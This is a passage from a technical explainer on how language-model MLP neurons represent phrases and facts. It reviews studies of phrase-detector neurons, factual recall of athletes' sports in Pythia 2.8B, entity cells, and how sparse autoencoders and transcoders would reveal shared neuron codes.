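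This is weaker evidence than the three neurons. The circle has one output neuron per feature, so only the storage is shared, and the team says that other factors could produce the same weights. A dedicated phrase detector could also have these weights. The one-neuron-per-athlete network had no superposition, but its input weights and negative bias still had to be multiplied by 4 for it to work cleanly with GELU.

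### Dedicated neurons for French

Other features in the same models seem to have their own neurons. Gurnee and colleagues used proceedings of the European Parliament to find a neuron in the 70-million-parameter model that fires on French text and hardly anywhere else. They also found a neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model that fires on the word "return" only in code written in Go.

Their explanation is that such features are so common and useful that avoiding interference is worth dedicating a whole neuron to each. Most of these neurons are in the middle layers, after the phrase neurons. But it's hard to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and a random sample could easily miss a rare second meaning.

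The evidence that the model uses the French neuron is stronger than any for phrases. When the team fixed the neuron's activation at zero, the model's loss on French passages rose by 8% on average, while its loss on other languages barely changed. In the largest model, switching off one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. That model has 524,288 neurons, compared with 12,288 in the first, so the feature may be spread over more of them. The number of neurons needed for compound words, though, hardly changed with model size.

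### Phrase detectors in OPT models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded what made each neuron fire, rather than choosing phrases and looking for neurons that detect them. They used Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models have ReLU neurons, so a neuron that isn't firing has an activation of exactly zero.

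They count a neuron as a detector of single tokens only if one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations and it fires at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appears. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 such neurons, which together cover over 10,000 tokens. The tokens for one neuron are usually variants of a single word, such as "security" with and without a capital letter.

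To find neurons that detect three-token sequences (trigrams), Voita and colleagues used the same rule but allowed up to 50 trigrams per neuron. Larger models had more of these neurons, and the number of trigrams covered jumped at 30 billion parameters. Each layer mostly covered trigrams that earlier layers had not.

In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired across more than 20 million tokens. At first sight this contradicts the picture of early layers crowded with shared neurons, because a layer short of neurons should not leave so many unused. Voita and colleagues suggest the opposite arrangement, in which early layers have few enough simple patterns to give many of them dedicated neurons, and later layers have too many concepts for that.

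The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Selecting neurons with few triggers will find dedicated neurons wherever they exist, but it doesn't rule out shared ones beside them. A trigram detector with 50 unrelated triggers is polysemantic, so other neurons would be needed to identify which of the 50 is present. A neuron that responds to one rare token can also be selected if that token occurs in only a few contexts. The trigger counts come from about 5 million tokens, whereas finding the German words that activate neuron 111 took billions. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that the silent neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data.

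Architecture could also explain part of the difference. OPT's 350-million-parameter model has no silent neurons and no sparse detectors of this kind. Unlike the other OPT models, it normalises activations after each attention and MLP block instead of before. If this small change has such a large effect, findings from one model family are weak evidence about another.

### From a probe to a mechanism

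A successful probe shows only that a property can be read from a layer. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and reached 90% accuracy with about 1,024 neurons. They think the probe detected some reaction to an unexpected ending rather than a representation of falsehood. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale and put a successful probe near the bottom. The upper levels require changing the feature inside the network and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

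Nor does an improvement from one neuron to five show that the layer has a pattern code. Suppose a feature has no codeword, only loosely related neurons that each fire on 80% of the inputs with the feature and 10% of those without it, as in the earlier example of combining unreliable neurons. Compare this with a codeword whose neurons always fire for the feature and also fire on 10% of other inputs. If the errors are independent and a fifth of the examples are positive, the best cut-offs give these F1 scores:

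| Arrangement | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely related neurons | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| A codeword | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both rows rise, but a rising curve fits either arrangement because nobody knows the firing rates in advance. How often the neurons fire together distinguishes the arrangements better. All five fire on 33% of positive inputs in the first arrangement and on every positive input in the second.

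A probe can also improve because it combines several dedicated neurons. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a layer could represent a living female soccer player with one neuron for each of the three properties. Similarly, a layer could represent the phrase "social security" with a "social" neuron and a "security" neuron, whose sum would pass a cut-off only when both words are present. The three published neurons don't work like this, because they mostly don't activate for either word alone.

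The MLP layer may not have computed the phrase at all. Each probe looks for only one phrase, and a plain weighted sum can recognise one pair of words, though it fails when it has to accept several pairs. Even an untrained layer could therefore do well. In a layer of 8,192 neurons with random, normally distributed weights and inputs of just two words, about one neuron will by chance have weights more than 2.29 standard deviations above the mean for both "social" and "security". If the cut-off is the sum of these two weights, "social" followed by another word reaches it only if that word's weight is at least as high as the one for "security", which happens at most about 1.1% of the time. In a dataset like the one for the compound words, this untrained neuron would have an F1 score of about 0.98.

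An untrained layer would do worse on real inputs, which contain many more than two words, but the calculation shows why a trained model's score needs a baseline. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) gives a related reason for caution, because passing word vectors through a random two-layer MLP made them look more like a set of sparse features in superposition.

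Several tests could narrow down what the three "social security" neurons do, and the 2023 study includes only some of them:

| Test | What it would show | In the 2023 study, for phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Run the neurons on varied text | Whether they are dedicated or shared | Yes: they are shared |
| Compare neurons with random mixtures | Whether neurons matter as units | Yes: neurons did better |
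| Probe the MLP layer's input | Whether the phrase was readable before the layer | No |
| Keep the trained attention but give the MLP random weights | Whether training produced the detectors | No |
| Count how often the whole group fires | Whether the neurons form a codeword or are loose clues | No |
| Switch off the group | Whether the model uses it | No, only for other features |
| Move the activity to another phrase's neurons | Whether the set of neurons determines the phrase | No |

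The last test worked in the toy network trained on the fourth power of the error. In a language model, researchers could take a text with "blood pressure", silence that phrase's neurons and activate those for "social security". If the model then predicted "benefits" as the next word more often, and the same activity in other neurons had no such effect, that would be direct evidence that the model identifies "social security" from this group of neurons.

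Switching neurons off doesn't always give a clear answer. Gurnee and colleagues switched off single neurons that predicted a person's gender, occupation or whether they were alive, and this had very little effect on the model's ability to classify people by these facts. Either the model had already computed the facts and the neurons only responded to the result, or other neurons compensated for the loss. To test a pattern code, researchers would have to switch off the whole group and check that only the phrase is affected, because the shared neurons also serve other phrases.

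### Evidence from newer models

Later research has confirmed that early MLP layers combine tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) used typos to split words that are normally a single token, then compared each MLP layer's output at the last piece with the vector for the whole word. For 70% of the words, at least one layer's output matched.

Busigin and Pinter went further by intervening. They compared pairs of split words in Llama 2-7B, one of which the model reassembled well and the other badly. For each pair they copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one. They then measured how much closer the final representation came to the successful word, as a share of the gap between the two runs:

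| Pair | Copying the attention output of layer 1 | Copying the MLP output of layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same first piece ("fo-lder", "fo-od") | 1% | 53% |
| Same last piece ("po-or", "err-or") | 53% | less than 28% |

Most of the effect comes from attention when only the first piece differs, since attention carries information about that piece to the last position. When only the last piece differs, attention has almost nothing new to transfer, and the MLP produces the difference. Removing the MLP's output in layer 1 lowered the similarity to the whole word from 0.95 to 0.78. The same split between attention and the MLP appeared in all twelve models tested, from eight families.

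This evidence is causal, unlike the evidence for the phrase neurons, but it concerns whole layers. The method also needs the whole word for comparison, so it covers only words that have their own token, and "social security" has none.

Busigin and Pinter also multiplied the MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4. The similarity changed gradually, rising up to a factor of 1 (the normal strength) and then falling. They take this to rule out a discrete lookup, in which a neuron fires for its word and produces a stored output. But the neurons' activations are already set before the output is scaled, so this test can't reveal thresholds inside the neurons. Gradually weakening the signal from the first piece before it enters the MLP would be a better test.

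*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that, in every 12-layer model it examined, fewer than 1% of the neurons in any layer strongly distinguished between senses of the same word. Groups of neurons might still distinguish them, but this result doesn't show that they do. According to the paper, inputs containing the same word also share neurons for that reason alone, which can distort measures of superposition. The phrase probes' negative examples contain the same words as the positive ones, which guards against this problem.

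A transcoder is a network that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer, with more units than the layer but only a few active at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many of the features found this way are "neurons in disguise". If this is also true of phrases, more of them may have their own neuron than the 2023 results suggest.

Small groups of neurons can control what a model does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. When a model has to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small sets of neurons handle steps such as identifying the state, and changing their activity changes the answer. But none of these newer studies intervened on the neurons that detect a particular phrase. As in 2023,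 there is good evidence that the pattern code for "social security" describes which neurons fire, but whether the model uses this pattern remains untested.

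## Factual recall: a direct test in a language model

Gurnee and colleagues showed which neurons fire for a phrase, but not how the layer computes with them. In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts from December 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain such a computation neuron by neuron. They studied how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays, because they expected the model to share neurons heavily on this task.

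### From a language model to five MLP layers

Google DeepMind tested Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model it found that could do the task for many athletes. Each prompt stated that Tiger Woods plays golf and then asked for another athlete's sport, which was always baseball, basketball or American football. The team kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They set this threshold to limit lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random among three sports would be right about a third of the time.

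They then removed as much of the model as they could while checking how often the rest still gave the right sport:

| Simplification, added to those above it | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100%, because of how the team chose the athletes |
| Replace everything from layer 16 on with a linear readout | 98% |
| Apply the readout after layer 6 | about 90% |
| Remove the text before the name, and all attention from layer 2 on | 85% |
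| Fix the output of MLP layer 1 at its average | 81% |

The readout comes from the model's own weights, so there is no need to train a probe. Attention head L16H20, in layer 16, copies information from the athlete's name to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the sport. Multiplying this head's weights by the model's output weights gives a score for each sport.

For athletes with two-token names, the team could also fix the attention patterns in layers 0 and 1. The input to layer 2 is then the sum of a vector for the first name, a vector for the last name, and a constant. MLP layers 2 to 6 transform this sum so that the readout can extract the sport. This reduced model is right 86% of the time on a filtered set of names. It has to combine the names nonlinearly, because a plain sum fails when surnames are swapped.

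The five layers have about 50,000 neurons and over 250 million weights, while recording which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays takes only about 2,400 bits. Storing the sports alone therefore doesn't require sharing neurons. The team expected sharing because the same layers also have to handle all the other facts the model has learned, which they guessed number more than 50,000.

### Two hypotheses

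The team's simpler hypothesis, "single-step detokenization", treats the neurons in all five layers as if they formed one layer. Each neuron takes the two names directly as input, fires for a group of athletes, and outputs every fact the model has stored about them. A neuron that covers Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan also fires for "Tim Jordan", and it promotes Duncan's facts whenever it promotes Jordan's. But different neurons cover different groups, so together they form a pattern code that is read out directly as facts. Suppose 30 neurons fire for Jordan and each covers 20 other athletes, chosen at random from the 1,500. Then all 30 promote a fact true only of Jordan, while usually at most one promotes a fact true only of any one of the others.

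In the alternative, "hash and lookup", the early layers turn each name into a vector nearly unrelated to the vector for any other name, even when the names share a word. Programmers call a function that scrambles its input this way a hash. Later layers store the facts. For example, a basketball neuron could have input weights equal to the sum of all basketball players' hashes. If the hashes are nearly at right angles, this neuron fires for the players but not for "Michael Duncan", whose hash is unlike Michael Jordan's or Tim Duncan's.

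Google DeepMind stated both hypotheses in a deliberately strong form to get clear predictions, without expecting either to be exactly true:

| Question | Single-step detokenization | Hash and lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Do later layers need the outputs of earlier ones? | No | Yes |
| Do the same neurons matter for every fact about a person? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Which neurons combine the two names? | Those that output the sport | Earlier ones |
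| Can a probe read the sport after the early layers? | Partly | No better than chance |
| Do early layers treat known and unknown names alike? | No | Yes |

### Are the neurons working in parallel?

To test whether the layers work independently, the team cut the connection between each pair of layers in turn. They replaced the earlier layer's output with its average over athletes, but only in the input to the later layer, so the final readout still received the earlier layer's real output. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the team cut connections from layer 2. If all neurons read the names directly, these cuts should have done little harm.

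This is only weak evidence against parallel neurons. Layer 2 might change every name in the same way, for instance by doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might have come to depend on that change. Cutting the connection would then hurt the model's performance even though layer 2 computed nothing about particular athletes.

Another test used nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan. The team replaced each neuron's activation at "Jordan" with its average over athletes, one neuron at a time, and measured how much the probability of each correct answer changed. If every neuron outputs all of Jordan's facts, a neuron that matters for one fact should matter for the other eight. But the correlations between facts were very low. Only one of the 36 pairs, the year the NBA drafted him and a year he played at the Olympics, had even a moderate correlation, possibly because both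 answers are years.

This result is evidence against neurons that output everything about a person, but not against pattern codes in general. In the six-neuron athlete network, neurons 4, 5 and 6 all fire for Michael Jordan, but the readout for "plays basketball" uses neurons 4 and 5 but not 6. A readout for another fact could use neuron 6. Removing single neurons can also give misleading results if other neurons compensate for the loss.

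The most detailed test used the non-linear excess, which is 0 for a plain sum of contributions from the two names and positive for an AND. To calculate it, the team combined about 100 first names with about 100 last names. For each athlete, this gives one full name that matches both the athlete's names, about 100 that match only the first name, about 100 that match only the last name, and about 10,000 that match neither.

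A neuron can have a large excess because it combines the names itself or because an earlier neuron did so. To separate these cases, the team measured the excess just before and just after each neuron's GELU and credited the neuron only with the increase. If the excess is 0.8 before and 1 after, the credit is 0.2. They multiplied each neuron's credit by its direct effect on head L16H20, added up the results, and compared the total with the excess in the final sport score.

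If detokenization happened in a single step, the ratio would be near 100%, but the median was about 23%. Many neurons that contribute directly to the sport must therefore use combinations of names that earlier neurons have already computed. The exact figure depends on several choices, such as counting only neurons whose excess increased and treating a negative excess before the GELU as zero. The team tried to account for neurons that use the negative part of the GELU, but this didn't bring the ratio close to 100%. They found the result robust to their choices, but were wary of relying heavily on such a complicated measurement.

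### Is there a separate hashing stage?

If the early layers only hash, they should carry no usable information about an athlete's sport. The team trained linear probes on 80% of the names and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this with ten random splits for each layer. Testing on separate names is essential because the residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, enough for a linear probe to fit almost any assignment of sports to 1,200 training names. If the hash were truly random, the probe's accuracy on new names would be at chance, which is one third.

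The probes were already right about half the time on the sum of the two name vectors, probably because some name tokens are distinctive enough to suggest the sport. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, which rules out a stage of pure hashing. It rose most between layers 4 and 5, so the later layers may still specialise somewhat in looking up facts.

A comparison of known and unknown names was also evidence against pure hashing. MLP outputs were larger for known names, so the early layers treat familiar names differently. The difference appeared even in layer 1, which the model hardly needs to find the sport. The team found that layer 1 instead helps later attention heads detect whether the name belongs to an athlete.

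One prediction of hashing did hold. The team took two known names, such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and found the midpoint between a layer's outputs for them. They did the same for the swapped names, "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", then measured the distance between the two midpoints, which is zero if the layer is linear. They divided this distance by the one they got when two arbitrary unknown names replaced the swapped ones, so a score of 100% means that the swapped names resemble the originals no more than random names do.

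| Where the team measured | How far the linear structure is broken |
|---|---|
| Input to layer 2 | 0% |
| Outputs of MLP layers with randomly shuffled weights | 20% to 40% |
| Outputs of the trained MLP layers | mostly 60% to 70% |
| Residual stream after layer 2 | about 30% |
| Residual stream after layer 6 | about 50% |

Any nonlinear layer breaks linear structure to some extent, but the trained layers break it much more than the shuffled ones. A score below 100% isn't evidence against a pattern code. If the random-name distance is a root-mean-square average, the six-neuron athlete network scores 50% for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan and about 74% on average over all pairs of athletes, even though it separates every valid name from every invalid one. The test therefore supports hashing in the narrow sense of making names less alike, but it can't show that hashing is all the early layers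 do.

### A neuron for baseball

Although the computation is spread over many neurons, one neuron in layer 5 has a recognisable role. Given one athlete who plays baseball and one who doesn't, both chosen at random, it activates more strongly on the baseball player 89.3% of the time. (This figure is called the ROC AUC, and guessing would give 50%.)

The model also uses this neuron. When the team fixed its activation at the average over athletes, the model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability given to "baseball" fell from about 85% to 75%. Setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559 and lowered the typical probability to 57%. This one neuron out of about 50,000 therefore makes a sizeable difference, but the model still usually favours the right sport without it.

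The neuron's input weights partly line up with the direction it writes to, so part of what it does is strengthen a result that earlier layers have computed. Yet when the team removed this direction and two related ones from its input weights, the AUC fell only from about 89% to 83%. The neuron is probably also polysemantic. In news text it responded mostly to baseball-like contexts, but in Wikipedia articles it also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping".

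The team also tried to find out whether the neuron recognises individual players. From each athlete's vector, they removed everything that could be written as a combination of the roughly 1,500 other athletes' vectors. On what was left, the neuron's AUC was still about 60%. They later realised that a neuron that merely amplified "baseball" could also score above 50%, so the result doesn't establish, as it first seemed to, that the neuron uses information specific to each player. If every baseball player's vector is a shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of random noise, the noisy vectors don't capture the shared direction perfectly, and some of it survives the removal.

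### What the study refuted

The tests refute a mechanism in which a single parallel layer of neurons reads the names directly and each neuron supports all the facts about its athletes. They also refute hashing that doesn't depend on which names the model knows. They don't refute pattern codes built up over several layers, where early neurons could combine the names, later neurons could combine those results, and different facts could depend on different parts of the pattern. None of the tests examined which neurons fire together for each athlete, or moved one athlete's activity onto another's neurons, as was done in the toy network trained on the fourth power of the error.

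The evidence is also compatible with a mixed version of hash and lookup, according to Google DeepMind. In this version, the early layers make names less alike while already carrying some information about the sport. Google DeepMind considers it extremely hard to falsify, so it is a weak conclusion.

The team judged that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. They advised treating the early layers as a table that produces a vector for each name, and studying what the vector represents instead of how the layers compute it. In a later retrospective, one of them called the results fairly negative and took them as a reason to pursue other approaches, such as transcoders.

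In a separate post of the series, the Google DeepMind team attributes the difficulty to the task being mostly memorisation. No rule connects Tim Duncan's name with basketball, so a network can store the association without any meaningful intermediate steps. The team also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers and, despite knowing all the data, found them no easier to interpret. Memorisation explains why the search could fail, but it isn't evidence that there was no structure to find. A pattern code can use arbitrary codewords and still have a simple structure, as the toy networks showed.

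### Adding up evidence at the output

Voting does occur later in the same model, once it has looked up the name. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia 2.8B completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four kinds of contribution to the answer:

- Subject heads are attention heads that read from "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as Italy and Rome.
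- Relation heads read from "country" and promote many countries, such as Italy and Spain.
- Mixed heads read from both and do both jobs.
- MLP layers promote many answers of the right type.

Each contribution alone may favour a wrong answer, but Italy has the highest total because it gets support both as a fact about the Colosseum and as a country. Rome gets mainly the first kind of support, and Spain mainly the second. Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif. One sign of it is that some subject heads promote facts that don't answer the prompt, such as "basketball" for "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

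This addition resembles single-step detokenization but happens at a later stage. Subject heads read a vector that already contains facts about the subject, so their outputs don't explain how the early layers got from "Michael" and "Jordan" to those facts.

Addition alone also can't handle every question. Suppose one person was born in France and died in Spain, and another was born in Spain and died in France. If the model's score for France relative to Spain is the sum of one number for the person and one for the question, it can't get both people's birth and death countries right, as in the swapped-surname problem. A model could avoid this if the question changed what a head reads, and Chughtai and colleagues note that the attention of subject heads sometimes depends on the question.

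### Layers built to store facts

One can study what an MLP layer needs to store facts by building one, instead of taking a trained model apart. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) give each subject and each possible answer a vector. The layer stores a fact if its output for the subject has a larger dot product with the right answer's vector than with any other answer's. With F subjects and V answers there are V^F possible sets of facts, so the weights need at least F log₂(V) bits to be able to store any of them.

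The layer first converts the subject's vector into a short code of about log F numbers, then expands the code linearly into the output. The code can be this short because a random projection into a few dimensions usually keeps different answers distinguishable. In experiments, the design needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the best earlier construction. As in a pattern code, a few numbers together identify one of many items, but the numbers are graded and no particular set of neurons has to fire.

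A follow-up from the same Stanford group brings the method closer to the problem of names. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, build a layer that compares its input with every stored subject and adds up the associated answers, each weighted by the square of the overlap. To see why squaring helps, give every first and last name its own direction, all at right angles, and represent a full name by the sum of its two directions, scaled to length 1. Two names that share one part then have an overlap of 0.5. If the layer has stored "basketball" for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the total weight on "basketball" is:

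| Input | Plain overlaps | Squared overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Tim Jordan | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

With squared overlaps, a cut-off of 0.75 separates the real names from the swapped ones, which no cut-off can do with plain overlaps. Each neuron in the layer multiplies two random weighted sums of the input, and together the neurons approximate the squared overlaps without storing a list of subjects to compare. Every neuron contributes to every fact, so the code is dense and has no small codewords, as in the circuit that Newgas's network learned for the ANDs of all pairs.

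The interference comes from the other stored facts. When vectors point evenly in all directions, Garcia and colleagues show that the right answer beats every wrong one by at least

1 − C × √(F log F / (m × d))

where m is the number of neurons, d the number of dimensions and C a constant. The number of weights is proportional to m × d, so it has to grow in proportion to F log F, which matches the theoretical minimum. Assigning each fact to its own neuron would scale worse. Their best version still needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent, so training finds something more efficient than any of these designs.

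The size of the gap matters inside a transformer because attention delivers only an approximate copy of the subject's vector. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues found that a layer could store every fact correctly in isolation and still give wrong answers when attention supplied its input. Storing more facts can make this worse. Spreading out the answer vectors in the earlier design increased capacity, but they report that it also destabilised the training of transformers that used the layer.

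These constructions show that a single MLP layer can store arbitrary facts about two-part names, so Pythia's use of several layers isn't mathematically necessary. How a pretrained model stores such facts can't be inferred from them, because Garcia and colleagues tested their layers only in one-layer transformers, and their neurons multiply two sums, which Pythia's neurons don't do.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes small trained transformers that store facts in embeddings rather than in the MLP. Each subject's embedding, the vector the network learns for it, contains all its facts in superposition, and the MLP selects the requested one. The researchers replaced all the facts with new random ones and encoded these in the embeddings. Without retraining, the same MLP still recalled many of them. But this works most easily when a subject has its own embedding. A language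 model has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan" before it can have a vector for the person, because each name belongs to many people.

### Single neurons for famous names

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) studied another model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found something much closer to one neuron per person. They looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond strongly and consistently whenever a prompt mentions a particular person, place or other entity. For each of 200 popular entities, they picked the neuron with the highest score for strength and consistency. For 99% of the entities, this neuron was in layers 0 to 5 out of 28.

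They then tested whether the model uses these neurons. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a measure of recall for facts about him from 1 to 0.12, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. This intervention is harsher than switching a neuron off, because it reverses the neuron's output and triples its size. It shows that changing the neuron can disrupt recall of one entity, but not how much the model normally depends on that neuron.

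In a further test, they replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", gave X the average activations for an entity, and activated one neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name:

| Neuron activated at "X" | Correct answer among the top five predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| Another entity's neuron | 1.8% |
| The right entity's neuron | 63.3% |

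Activating several neurons instead of one helped with only one more entity. This is strong evidence that single neurons can give access to many facts about a famous entity. However, Yona and colleagues chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity, which makes the success rate somewhat optimistic. The same neuron also ranked first for both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Troy and Helen of Troy, so at least some of the neurons may respond to a word rather than to one entity.

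The search ranks neurons one at a time, so it is good at finding dedicated neurons but could easily miss a pattern code. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found much weaker effects in other models, including Llama and Mistral. Less famous people may also have to share neurons even if Obama doesn't. In Pythia, the test on Michael Jordan's nine facts is evidence against an entity cell for him in layers 2 to 6, because disabling such a neuron should have damaged all nine facts together, and the correlations between them should have been high.

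## What pattern codes mean for tools that read networks

Researchers usually look for a language model's features with general tools that describe single neurons, learn directions from the activations, or decompose the weights. A pattern code would look different through each tool.

A small code makes the differences easy to see. It has seven features and six neurons, and each feature raises the two neurons in its codeword by 1:

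| Feature | Codeword |
|---|---|
| A | 110000 |
| B | 101000 |
| C | 100100 |
| D | 001100 |
| E | 010010 |
| F | 010001 |
| G | 000011 |

Every neuron serves two or three features, and no two codewords share more than one neuron.

### Labels for single neurons

The simplest tool collects the inputs that activate a neuron most and describes what they have in common. For neuron 1, the description would be "A, B or C", and these features may be unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a list can be accurate, but it leaves out the other neurons needed to tell which item is present.

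Labels based on a neuron's strongest activations may also miss some of the features it helps identify, because a weaker activation can still complete a codeword. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that a neuron's strongest activations are about as consistent in meaning as those of learned features, but that the consistency drops when the sample includes weaker ones.

### A latent for each codeword

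Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active units, or latents. If x is the list of activations, latent i has the value

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

and the reconstruction is b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the latent's direction. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the latents' activations, which keeps most of them at zero. For a layer of 512 neurons, the team trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents.

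Each latent applies a cut-off to a weighted sum over neurons, just like the matching score for a codeword. In the small code, a latent for A could compute

ReLU(neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1)

and have the direction 110000. It is 1 when A is present alone and 0 when any other feature is present alone. Seven latents of this kind reconstruct every single-feature input exactly, so the autoencoder has one latent per codeword.

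Now let B and C be present together. Their codewords overlap at neuron 1, so the activations are 201100:

| Latent | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actual value | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's latent gives a false alarm because neuron 1's activation of 2 makes up for neuron 2 being inactive. D's latent gives a false alarm because B and C together activate both of D's neurons.

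Training could choose other weights, but no weights would make A's latent correct for every pair of features:

| Features present | Activations |
|---|---|
| A and D | 111100 |
| A and G | 110011 |
| Total | 221111 |
| B and C | 201100 |
| E and F | 020011 |
| Total | 221111 |

As in the swapped-surname problem, the totals are equal, so any weighted sum that is positive for both inputs with A must also be positive for at least one of the inputs without A.

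An iterative decoder can avoid the error by trying a codeword, subtracting it and checking what remains. For 201100, A can't be active because neuron 2 is silent. Subtracting D leaves 200000, which no other codeword fits. Subtracting B leaves 100100, which is C. All 128 combinations of the seven on-off features give different activations, so a complete search always finds the right combination. If features vary in strength, the search must also favor explanations with fewer features. For example, A at strength 1 with D and G at 0.5 gives the same activations as B, C, E and F each at 0.5.

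Bricken and colleagues chose the single-step method partly because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model can't access. A neuron in the next layer also computes one weighted sum and applies one nonlinearity, so it would make the same kind of error on A. The autoencoder's imperfect decoding may therefore be closer to the model's own than a perfect decoding would be.

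### Finding a codeword and explaining how it arose

An autoencoder trained on neuron activations describes a layer after its neurons have fired. It can find the neurons that fire for "social security", but it doesn't show how the two words made them fire.

A transcoder imitates the whole layer, so it does describe a computation. One of its latents might compute ReLU(social + security − 1) and write everything the layer normally adds for the phrase "social security". This could accurately describe what the layer does, but it replaces a group of shared neurons with one dedicated unit, so it doesn't show that the neurons are shared.

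Parameter decomposition keeps the original neurons and splits the network's weights into a sum of simple parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few on any one input. In the toy network trained on the fourth power of the error, a natural split of the input weights would have 100 parts, each holding one feature's weights to all 50 neurons. The large weights in each part would be the feature's codeword, and each neuron would have large weights in about 11 parts.

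| Tool | What it takes apart | How a feature with a codeword would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron labels | Single neurons | One item in several neurons' lists |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | A latent with weights on the codeword's neurons |
| Transcoder | The map from input to output | A dedicated unit in place of the shared neurons |
| Parameter decomposition | Weights | A part that feeds the codeword's neurons |

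*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* gives some idea of how often transcoders find something other than single neurons. It examined 13 published transcoders and counted a latent as a copy of a neuron if its input and output weights closely matched that neuron's. In late layers, these copies typically made up about half or more of all latent activations, but in the early layers of two models examined closely, the share was near zero.

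Two-word phrases were the main exception. For 1,500 phrases, the paper looked at the text that most strongly activated the latent or neuron selected by a sparse probe. The latent fired on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. The selected neurons still scored a mean AUC of 0.988 on the probing test, much like the shared phrase neurons in the Pythia models. The colour red was another exception. Three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B responded to it, and transcoder latents that combined two to four neurons identified it cleanly.

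Codewords should produce results like these, but the transcoder may have introduced the features itself. When the researchers retrained transcoders from different random starts, most of the latents that reappeared were copies of neurons. They also compared how small changes to the input affect the output in the transcoder and in the real layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder and the neuron copies alone both scored about 0.3, while all other latents together scored about 0.05. Latents that captured real codewords should have added to the agreement, so this is evidence against codewords in the late layer tested. But in one training setup the other latents had stayed close to their random starting directions, so the transcoder may have failed to learn codewords that were there. The paper leaves open what its results imply for computation in superposition.

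### Tests where the answer is known

Researchers can check these tools on artificial data, where they know the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 latents.

When all features were equally common, a type of autoencoder called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the data. With frequencies as uneven as those in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, and almost all the features they found were among the most frequent. This is discouraging for finding phrases,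 since most are rare. However, the features' directions were spread over all dimensions, so the experiment doesn't show how well autoencoders recover sparse codewords.

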